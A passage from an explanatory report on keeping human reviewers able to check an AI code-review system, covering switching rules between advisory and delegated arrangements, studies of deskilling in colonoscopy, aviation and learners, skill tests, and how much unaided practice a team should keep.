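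The results on awareness are also mixed. Vogl and colleagues write that aviators anticipated events better without explanations, but the averages were much better with explanations. Aviators did understand the situation somewhat less well with explanations, mainly when the handover was forced.

The case for voluntary handover is stronger. Understanding averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 with forced handover. Scores on the radio task (not in the table) averaged about 69 and 44 out of 100, respectively. However, the measure of understanding included a question about which tasks had recently been automated, and people are more likely to remember a switch they made themselves. With voluntary handover, aviators were also slightly worse at reporting what was currently happening, perhaps because the suggestions took some of their attention.

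While the fuel task was automated, aviators spent about 13 per cent of their viewing time on it when handover was voluntary and about 26 per cent when it was forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust, but the automation was wrong fairly often, so less looking could also mean less careful checking. A trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference.

The study therefore gives good reason to avoid handovers that people can neither refuse nor reverse. It did not test a system that switches by itself but lets the person switch back, so it can't show whether aviators need to approve a handover beforehand or only need to be able to reverse it. The study gives little reason to hide explanations. The aviators without the panel could see from the switches which tasks were automated, so they still had the most basic transparency. The panel also contained extra controls, so its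 effects may not have come from the explanations.

The worry behind the recommendation is still reasonable, because someone handling four tasks at once has little attention to spare for reading. But engineers who spend 12 minutes on a change can take ten seconds to read why the arrangement is about to switch. The company could show the current arrangement at all times, give the reason in one line, and put the details behind a link.

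### A switching rule for the review team

The rule and all its figures are invented. The company normally uses the advisory arrangement, and ordinary days bring about 25 changes an hour.

1. If more than 35 changes arrive in an hour, the system proposes delegation to the lead engineer. Reading that many would take over 70 per cent of the team's time.
2. The lead engineer accepts or declines. If there is no answer, nothing changes.
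3. Changes that affect customers' bills always go to an engineer.
4. Everyone gets a message ten minutes before delegation starts, with the reason and the earliest time it can end. Engineers finish any change they have already opened.
5. Delegation lasts at least two hours, then ends once fewer than 30 changes arrive in an hour.
6. Any engineer can end it at once, and the system may not propose it again that day.

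The rule can go wrong because it depends on the number of changes, not their content. A sudden rush often has a single cause, such as a new product, and the new code may be unfamiliar to the AI. Suppose 80 such changes arrive in two hours and none affect bills. At the usual rate, 1.6 would be seriously faulty. If delegation worked as well as on ordinary days, it would miss 0.03 of these faults on average, compared with 0.16 under the advisory arrangement. But if it caught only 60 per cent of the faults in unfamiliar code, it would miss 0.64. Under the advisory arrangement, engineers would miss 0.4 even if the AI's marks were useless, because they catch 75 per cent of faults without it. The company could reduce this risk by adding an event trigger that keeps new products under the advisory arrangement until the AI has passed a test on them.

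The rule can also fail if nobody answers the proposal. The lead engineer is reviewing changes too, and is busiest when the message arrives. If 80 changes arrive each hour and the team tries to keep up, each change gets 7.5 minutes instead of 12, and the engineers start skipping things. If the company treated silence as consent, the system would delegate unless someone objected in time, and a lead engineer who had missed the message would not know that the AI was releasing changes that no one had read. It would be safer to send the proposal to a second named engineer after ten minutes, and to let changes wait if that engineer doesn't answer either.

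## Checking whether skills are being lost

The running example uses invented detection rates for people working during an outage: 40 per cent under delegation and 75 per cent under the advisory arrangement. A real company would have to measure its own rates. It would also have to find the reason for any low score, because people can do badly without AI for different reasons.

### Three engineers with the same score

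Suppose three engineers each review 20 faulty changes without the AI, and each catches 8. The first caught 15 in a similar test two years earlier, but has forgotten how to trace the effects of a change through the rest of the program. The second joined after the company introduced the AI and never learned to do this. The third still knows how, but has come to expect the AI's marks and now spends 5 minutes on each change instead of 18.

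The first engineer has lost a skill and needs practice, the second needs teaching from the beginning, and the third may only need a reason to read more carefully. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call the first problem "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks sound.

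A single test without the AI can't distinguish these engineers. Each explanation needs its own comparison:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Lost skill | The same person did better before, and still does badly with plenty of time and a reason to try. Colleagues who kept doing the work themselves have not declined. |
| Skill never gained | Recruits who learn the job with AI do worse than recruits assigned at random to learn it without. |
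| Less effort | The person spends less time on each case or gives up on more of them, and does well again as soon as the result matters. |

How quickly someone's performance recovers is only a rough guide to whether they had lost a skill. If they do well again within the hour, they probably weren't trying before. Recovery that takes a month of practice may mean they had lost the skill and relearned it.

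*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines the change in a person's capability as what they can do unaided after a period of AI use minus what they could do unaided before it. People also improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI, so the effect of the AI is the change in those who used it minus the change in similar people who did not. A company's records of AI use don't measure unaided capability, because they show only what people produce with the AI's help. Fan found no large-scale study of general-purpose AI assistants that linked people's records of use to their own later unaided performance.

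### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

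*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

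Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the period after the AI arrived would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, although the same doctors had reached 28.4 per cent before they had it. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the AI made care worse. But a company needs a measurement from before the AI arrived to make this comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated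 the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

The drop may have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the study could not adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

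Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates came from an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these were too rare for the study to detect a small difference.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose an ability in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. Their own study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have helped to distinguish reduced effort from reduced skill.

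van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the study, propose another explanation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

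A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

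| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate after the AI differed reliably from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues note that when the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors' decline may therefore be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

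The Norwegian result is weaker evidence that skills are safe than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible effects includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

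Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms for three years. In 4,712 examinations of matched patients, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, and the others stayed about the same. Like the Polish centres, this one ran examinations with and without AI over the same period, so the temporary effect that Pedersen and colleagues suggest should have appeared there too. But three years of experience may have offset it, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

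The three studies make a temporary drop in unaided detection plausible, but they don't show that experienced doctors forgot how to find adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, recording how long they spend looking, and continuing after the AI is withdrawn.

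### Pilots and accountants

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites three studies of pilots' skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that pilots who relied on automation had retained aircraft control better than the mental skills needed for manual flight. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

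The two studies of recent practice are observational, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Even so, the studies give the company a reason not to assume that its most senior engineers will cope best in an outage. An engineer with twenty years' experience who has reviewed little code since the AI arrived may do worse than a colleague with five years' experience who reviews changes every week.

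Casner and colleagues' result also fits a wider pattern. Arthur and colleagues (1998) reviewed research on skills that people had stopped using, and found that skills that are mainly mental or depend on accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Code review is both, so it probably fades faster too. The delegated engineers still review three changes a day each, which should make their decline slower than if they had stopped entirely, though these hard cases may give little practice at spotting a fault in an ordinary change.

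A complete loss of practice can make people forget even routine work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was withdrawn, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of lost knowledge than the colonoscopy study, because an accountant can't carry out a forgotten procedure just by trying harder. But the accountant study examined only one group, after more than a decade, so it doesn't show how much they had forgotten after one year or five.

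### People who are still learning

Experiments on learners can be more conclusive, because a researcher can choose a subject that nobody in the study knows yet. Any difference in final test scores then comes from what people learned rather than what they forgot.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what programmers learned with and without an AI assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. They completed two tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half could also use an AI assistant. All participants then took a quiz on what they had learned.

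The engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not "17 per cent lower" as news reports often say. According to Anthropic, where the researchers worked, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a bad sign for companies that need people to review code. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the engineers with AI learned less without saving much time.

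The scores also varied with how people used the AI. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. Shen and Tamkin identify six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it does not show whether the others would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

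A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided the first of these problems by assigning the type of help at random. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes how nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some worked as usual, some had a chatbot that could supply answers, and some had a tutor built on the same AI model that gave hints instead. These were the results compared with the students who had no AI:

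| | Score during practice | Score in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gave answers | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127 per cent higher | No reliable difference |

Neither practice score predicted the exam result. The unrestricted chatbot harmed learning, and changing how the AI responded seems to have prevented this. But the tutor did not make students reliably better at mathematics than ordinary practice did, even though they performed much better while using it. A manager who judged a training programme by the work recruits produced with AI could similarly overestimate how much they had learned.

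AI can also leave people better at their jobs. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies during customer conversations. The agents resolved an average of 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the newer and less skilled ones gained the most. When the AI was down, agents who had worked with it kept part of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. The evidence from outages is weaker than a randomised trial, because outages don't happen at random and may coincide with unusual traffic. But it comes from real work and from the situation that worries the software company.

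### Giving up sooner

A person who stops trying when AI is taken away can look as though they have lost a skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) distinguished giving up from losing a skill by including a "skip" button. In their first experiment, adults did 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had been given the answers and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped a problem had chosen not to try.

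Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the comparison group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. Skipping explains only part of the gap, because the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted (about 71 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent). Some people may also have tried less hard on the problems they attempted, which skip rates don't measure.

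The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. The second experiment fixed this with a test before the AI appeared. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent solved, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The results depended heavily on how people said they had used the AI:

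| Use of the AI in the second experiment | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65 per cent | 13 per cent |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 37 | 89 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Comparison group without AI | 277 | 77 per cent | 7 per cent |

People in the first three groups chose how to use the AI, so the differences between the groups may come from the people themselves as much as from how they used it. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because three easy problems are a poor measure of patience.

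People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group must have done worse because they had practised less during the session, had got used to quick answers, or both. An office could see a similar dip in performance on the first morning of an outage, even if every engineer's skills were intact. The dip might be smaller there, because an engineer who misses a serious fault faces consequences, while Liu and colleagues' participants lost nothing by giving up.

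### When help leaves people better or worse

The most likely explanation for these differences is that people keep or gain a skill when they still do the thinking it requires. Students who were given hints had to solve the problem themselves, unlike those who were given answers. Tsipursky suggests that the support agents learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted, and try again with the next one.

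Several other trials that Fan reviews fit this explanation. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who asked for explanations gained the most, and those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. But in Barcaui (2025), people could use a chatbot however they liked, and in a surprise test 45 days later they scored 11 percentage points below people who had studied in the traditional way.

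Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven. Three of the trials randomly assigned the kind of help, but none assigned how much of the thinking people did, and a student can read a hint as passively as an answer. More effort is also not always better. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), students who received only questions to reflect on were less likely to revise their work than students who were told what to change. Combining the two worked best.

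If the explanation is right, the advisory arrangement should do less harm than the delegated one, particularly if engineers read each change before they see the AI's marks. The support agents' experience is weak evidence that delegation is safe, because they saw every suggestion and dealt with every customer. The delegated engineers never see 170 of the 200 daily changes, so they can't learn from the AI's decisions on them.

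### A test for the review team

The company compared the two arrangements by having engineers review, without AI, changes that contained known faults. It can use the same test to detect a loss of skill, but it has to repeat the test over time and make some additions to it. All the figures for the company in this part are invented.

Each round needs changes that nobody on the team has seen, or engineers will recognise faults they found last time. The company could prepare a large pool of cases at the start and draw each round from it at random, so that later rounds are not harder or easier on average. Someone also has to make sure nobody uses AI during the test. Fan describes an online learning platform where students' results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones after the release of ChatGPT.

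The test must include sound changes as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an engineer could get full marks by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan give an example in which a team's detection rate rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent of errors without any change in skill, because the team becomes more suspicious and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent.

A standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") accounts for this. It converts the detection rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the second from the first:

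| | First test | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected | 75 per cent (0.67) | 75 per cent (0.67) |
| Sound changes rejected | 10 per cent (−1.28) | 30 per cent (−0.52) |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The engineers still catch three quarters of the faults, but they have become much worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones. An engineer should also have to name the fault, since rejecting a faulty change for the wrong reason doesn't show that they recognized it.

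To find out whether the arrangement caused a decline, the company needs a comparison group. It could choose five engineers by lot to work under delegation for a year while the other five stay with the advisory arrangement. Both groups should take the first test before the AI arrives, because both will be using it afterwards and both may get worse. In each round, every engineer reviews 8 faulty and 12 sound changes, which takes about a working day. The results might look like this:

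| Faults caught without AI | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated group | 30 of 40 | 16 of 40 | −35 points |
| Advisory group | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 | −5 points |

The delegated group has lost 30 points more than the advisory group. With so few faults, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about 2 to 58 points, so the company could barely conclude that delegation did harm. To detect a loss half as large with the same confidence, it would need about four times as many faults, or four days of testing per engineer in each round. A team of ten can therefore detect a collapse in its skills early, but to detect a gradual decline it would have to combine several rounds or share a test with other companies. It makes sense to test after three months, when the Polish doctors' detection had already fallen, and then every six months, since some losses may take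 years to appear.

The company should also record how many changes each engineer reviews without AI, to see whether those who practise more keep more of their skill. Organisations can easily overlook this. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 government auditors found the American aviation regulator poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

An announced test mainly measures what engineers can do when they try. To see what they normally do, the company could also plant a few faults in ordinary work on days when the checker is off, with a safeguard that stops the faults from reaching customers. Engineers should agree to this in advance but not know the dates. If they do well in the announced test but miss the planted faults and spend little time on each change, they are probably making less effort. If they do badly in both, lost skill is more likely.

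Testing without AI will not reveal whether engineers overlook faults in changes that the AI has approved. The company can check this by adding a batch of faulty changes that the AI wrongly reports as sound, and comparing the results with those for similar changes reviewed without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately.

Recruits have no earlier score to compare with. The company could assign half of them at random to learn reviewing without AI for their first six months, then test everyone without it. If it hires only two people a year, this will take too long. Comparing recruits with people who joined before the AI arrived is quicker but less reliable, because people hired in different years differ in other ways. *When the Scaffold Stays On* found a real difference in how older and newer cohorts practise, but its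 tests could not show that AI caused it. Until the company has better evidence, it can set a fixed standard, such as catching 15 of 20 faults with no more than 2 false alarms in 20 sound changes, and check whether each recruit meets it before joining the group that covers outages.

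## Deciding how much unaided practice to keep

If tests show that engineers are losing the ability to review changes without AI, the company still has to decide whether the loss matters, because practice takes time from other work and some skills aren't worth that time.

### Which skills to keep

A skill is worth keeping if someone will need it when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and nobody could relearn it or find a substitute before the work has to be done. It probably doesn't matter if the engineers forget how to check code formatting by eye, but they may still need to trace how a change affects customers' bills.

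*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that should affect how people delegate it to AI. Two of them, how easily someone can check the result and how easily someone can undo it, also help in deciding how much unaided practice to keep. A wrong word on a web page is easy to spot and correct, so the company loses little if the engineers stop practising that kind of review. It could lose much more if they stop practising the review of changes that delete customer records, because those changes can be hard to undo.

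Sometimes it is enough to keep part of a skill. For *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) interviewed pilots about planning flights. They preferred to let software do the exact calculations, but made rough estimates to check whether the output was plausible. They said novices were more likely to accept a wrong answer, for instance after typing in a wrong number. Similarly, an engineer may not need to find every place that a change affects, but should notice when the AI's list is far too short.

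### The case for letting a skill go

In the invented example, the checker works on 98 per cent of days, and on those days the delegated arrangement catches 98 per cent of serious faults. AI is also improving quickly, so engineers who practise now may be preparing for a failure that becomes rarer every year.

Practice also takes a lot of time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all ten engineers spend half a day a week reviewing changes without AI, and that this keeps their unaided detection rate at 75 per cent instead of the 40 per cent assumed for delegation. The practice takes 2,000 hours a year (10 engineers × 4 hours × 50 weeks). On each of the five outage days, the team misses 1 fault instead of 2.4, so the practice prevents 7 misses a year, or one for about every 290 hours of practice.

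The company could prevent the same misses almost for free by holding changes back until the checker is working again. It could also use outside reviewers or buy a second AI checker. If the second checker were also out of service on 2 per cent of days, and the two failed independently, both would be down on 0.04 per cent of days, or one working day in ten years. Gan and Gan argue for planning the upkeep of human skill, but accept that a company with a good alternative may need little or no upkeep.

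### The case for keeping it

The alternatives may fail at the same time as the checker. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. Two AI checkers might also run in the same data centre or miss the same type of fault. Some changes, such as an urgent security repair, can't wait a day, and outside reviewers don't know the company's programs.

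The engineers also use the skill while the checker is running. Under the delegated arrangement, they still judge the 30 hardest changes each day. When the company tests the checker, someone has to decide which changes are really faulty. A company with nobody able to do this would have to rely on the supplier's claims about how good the checker is.

A decision to stop unaided practice is hard to reverse, because rebuilding the skill may take months, or longer if everyone who could teach it has left.

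The figure of 290 hours per fault also depends on outages staying short. If the supplier withdrew the checker for 60 working days, a team without unaided practice would miss 84 more serious faults than a team that had practised, assuming neither team's ability changed in that time. Few companies can estimate the chance of such an outage from their own records. This is a reason to set a minimum standard for unaided detection, which doesn't require that estimate, rather than only minimizing average cost.

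### Working back from a detection target

Gan and Gan's framework converts a minimum standard into the amount of skill a team must already have when the checker fails. Its inputs are a detection target, the unaided capability required to meet it, the rate at which people lose that capability, and the delay before new training helps.

In this invented case, the team must catch 75 per cent of serious faults unaided while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of sound changes. It loses 10 per cent of its capability a month. Training that starts when the checker fails does not begin to help until four months later.

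1. **Convert the target into d′**, the measure of how well people tell faulty changes from sound ones. On the bell curve, 75 per cent corresponds to 0.674 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent to −1.645. The required d′ is 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.319.
2. **Convert d′ into capability.** Gan and Gan square d′, because the squares can be added when evidence comes from independent sources. This gives 5.38. They then subtract what people could do without training for the task, which they set at 0.25 in their own illustration. The team needs a capability of 5.13.
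3. **Allow for the loss.** The team must meet the target at the start and after one, two and three months. By then it has lost 10 per cent three times, which leaves 0.9³, or 0.729, of what it had. It must therefore start with 5.13 ÷ 0.729 = 7.04.
4. **Convert back into a detection rate.** Adding the 0.25 gives 7.29, whose square root is 2.70. Subtracting 1.645 leaves about 1.05, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85 per cent.

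| Months since the checker failed | Faults caught unaided |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 per cent |
| 1 | 82 per cent |
| 2 | 79 per cent |
| 3 | 75 per cent |

A team that started at exactly 75 per cent would be down to 64 per cent after three months, even if the company had ordered retraining on the first day.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to one input | Detection rate needed at the start |
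|---|---|
| None | 85 per cent |
| Team loses 5 per cent of capability a month | 80 per cent |
| Team loses 20 per cent a month | 94 per cent |
| Training first counts after seven months | 93 per cent |
| Team may reject 20 per cent of sound changes in an outage | 54 per cent, in a test that allows 5 per cent |

The last row shows an easy alternative to practice. If the engineers send back anything doubtful during an outage, they need much less skill to catch the same share of faults, but they wrongly reject about 39 sound changes each day instead of 10.

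For the company's usual one-day outages, 75 per cent at the start is enough. In a long outage, the engineers would be reviewing changes by hand all day, which is itself practice, so it is pessimistic to assume they would keep losing 10 per cent a month. Gan and Gan note that the requirement falls if such work maintains skill.

The calculation is more useful for setting a warning threshold while the checker is still running. If the team's unaided detection rate has dropped to 85 per cent and is still falling, the company has to start training now to keep it above 75 per cent. At a loss of 10 per cent a month, a team that began at 75 per cent would catch about 37 per cent after a year without practice, close to the 40 per cent assumed for delegation.

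The warning line is hard to measure precisely. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The difference between 85 and 75 per cent is 0.38 in d′, so the company would again have to combine several rounds. It could also replace the invented 10 per cent with its own estimate by comparing the scores with its records of practice.

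### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan also ask how much skill an organisation would keep if it simply minimised its costs. Their simulated organisation pays for practice and training and bears all the harm from errors it misses. It knows that skill fades, so it isn't being careless or short-sighted. They gave it three checkers of different quality and ran each until the organisation's skill had settled:

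| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100 per cent | 31 per cent | 0 |
| Errors caught, checker working | 86.8 per cent | 91.1 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| Errors caught, start of an outage | 75.0 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 21.5 per cent |
| Errors caught, ten periods into the outage | 77.8 per cent | 74.6 per cent | 71.5 per cent |

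These results are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the model's settings for illustration. The simulated checkers are out of service 20 per cent of the time, and an outage lasts about eight periods on average. The company's checker is far more dependable, so a cost-minimising manager would have even less reason to pay for practice.

The best checker leaves people least able to take over during an outage. It catches nearly every error by itself, so extra human skill prevents few misses on ordinary days, and the benefit of practice has to come mainly from outages. Over a long period, the organisation still does better with the best checker, missing 8.8 per cent of errors compared with 15.0 per cent with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 per cent if it has relied on the best checker and 23.0 per cent if it has relied on the weakest.

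An organisation that also wants a minimum standard must therefore impose one. In the model, requiring that people always be able to catch at least 50 per cent of errors unaided doesn't raise costs with the two weaker checkers, but raises them by about 15 per cent with the best one. Organisations that don't bear the full harm have even less reason to maintain people's skills. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it. This matters for the software company if its customers pay for most of the damage.

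The result assumes that human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. The company can find out which kind of tool it has by testing each engineer with and without the AI. If the AI raises the best engineers' scores more than the weakest engineers' scores, a better checker might strengthen the case for unaided practice.

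### Ways to supply practice

The simplest method is to schedule periods of manual work. In Volz, Yang and colleagues (2016), *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, participants did flight-planning calculations once every two weeks. One group always worked by hand, one alternated between manual work and an automated aid, and one used the aid in all three sessions between the first and the last. The group that relied most on the aid declined the most, and the alternating group came between the other two. The National Academies committee cites this study in favour of alternating.

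The full results in Volz's thesis are less encouraging. Of 59 students who started, 46 finished:

| | Accuracy by hand, first session | Accuracy by hand, last session | Workload rating, last session | Minutes taken, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Alternating | 75 per cent | 47 per cent | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Aid in between | 78 per cent | 37 per cent | 5.7 | 10 |

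The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Accuracy fell significantly more in the group that relied on the aid than in the group that always worked by hand, but the alternating group's drop did not differ significantly from either. The alternating students did, however, find the last session significantly less demanding than those who had relied on the aid.

Even the students who always worked by hand got much worse, mostly within the first two weeks. Volz suggests that they declined because nobody told them whether their answers were right. They had also only just learned the method, so experienced engineers would probably forget more slowly. Still, a company that sets aside Fridays for manual work may gain little if it doesn't tell engineers what they missed.

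Ordinary work also contains too few faults to practise on. An engineer who reviews ten changes in a weekly half-day would see a serious fault about once every five weeks, since only 4 changes in 200 have one. If the engineer's decision were final, faults that the AI would have caught could reach customers. The AI should therefore check the same changes afterwards, which would also give the engineer some feedback.

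A simulator avoids both problems. A pilot's simulator is an expensive machine, but a code reviewer's can be a collection of old changes with known faults. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. However, the exercises need to stay unpredictable. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a NASA study which found that pilots' practised responses to emergencies may not carry over to real flights, where events are less scripted.

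Planting errors makes the exercise part of everyday work. If someone puts a known fault into two of the ten changes, the engineer gets regular practice and soon learns for certain whether they caught it. But engineers learn to find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. They may also come to expect a fault in every fifth change, and so reject too many sound changes during a real outage. Varying the number of planted faults from week to week should help.

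The AI can also withdraw its help as people improve. A recruit might at first see the passages that the AI has marked, later see only how many faults it found, and finally see nothing until after deciding. The school experiment with a mathematics tutor gives this some support, but it tested hints, not the gradual removal of help. The method suits recruits better than experienced staff, because if the AI offers more help whenever someone's scores fall, an engineer whose skill is fading will get less practice when they need more.

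For the software company, a collection of old changes with known faults looks like the best starting point, because it is cheap and gives prompt feedback without risk to customers. Planting some faults in current work would then show whether the skill carries over to it.

### Practice rules for reactors and airliners

American regulations, published online as the eCFR, require a licensed nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay on active status. During these shifts, the operator must hold a post that requires a licence, carry out its duties and be responsible for them, according to the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*. Gan and Gan report that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming, and that every operator takes an operating test each year and practises certain abnormal events,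 on a simulator where necessary.

For reactors licensed under a framework published in March 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of operator and senior operator licenses* requires operators to follow a proficiency programme that the plant proposes and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves, rather than work a fixed number of shifts. Such a programme could tie practice more closely to the skills operators need, but it depends on the regulator's ability to judge each plant's proposal.

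Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, according to the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*. They may do these in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more take-offs and landings under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't mention flying without automation, so it does more to ensure recent experience of the aircraft than practice at flying by hand.

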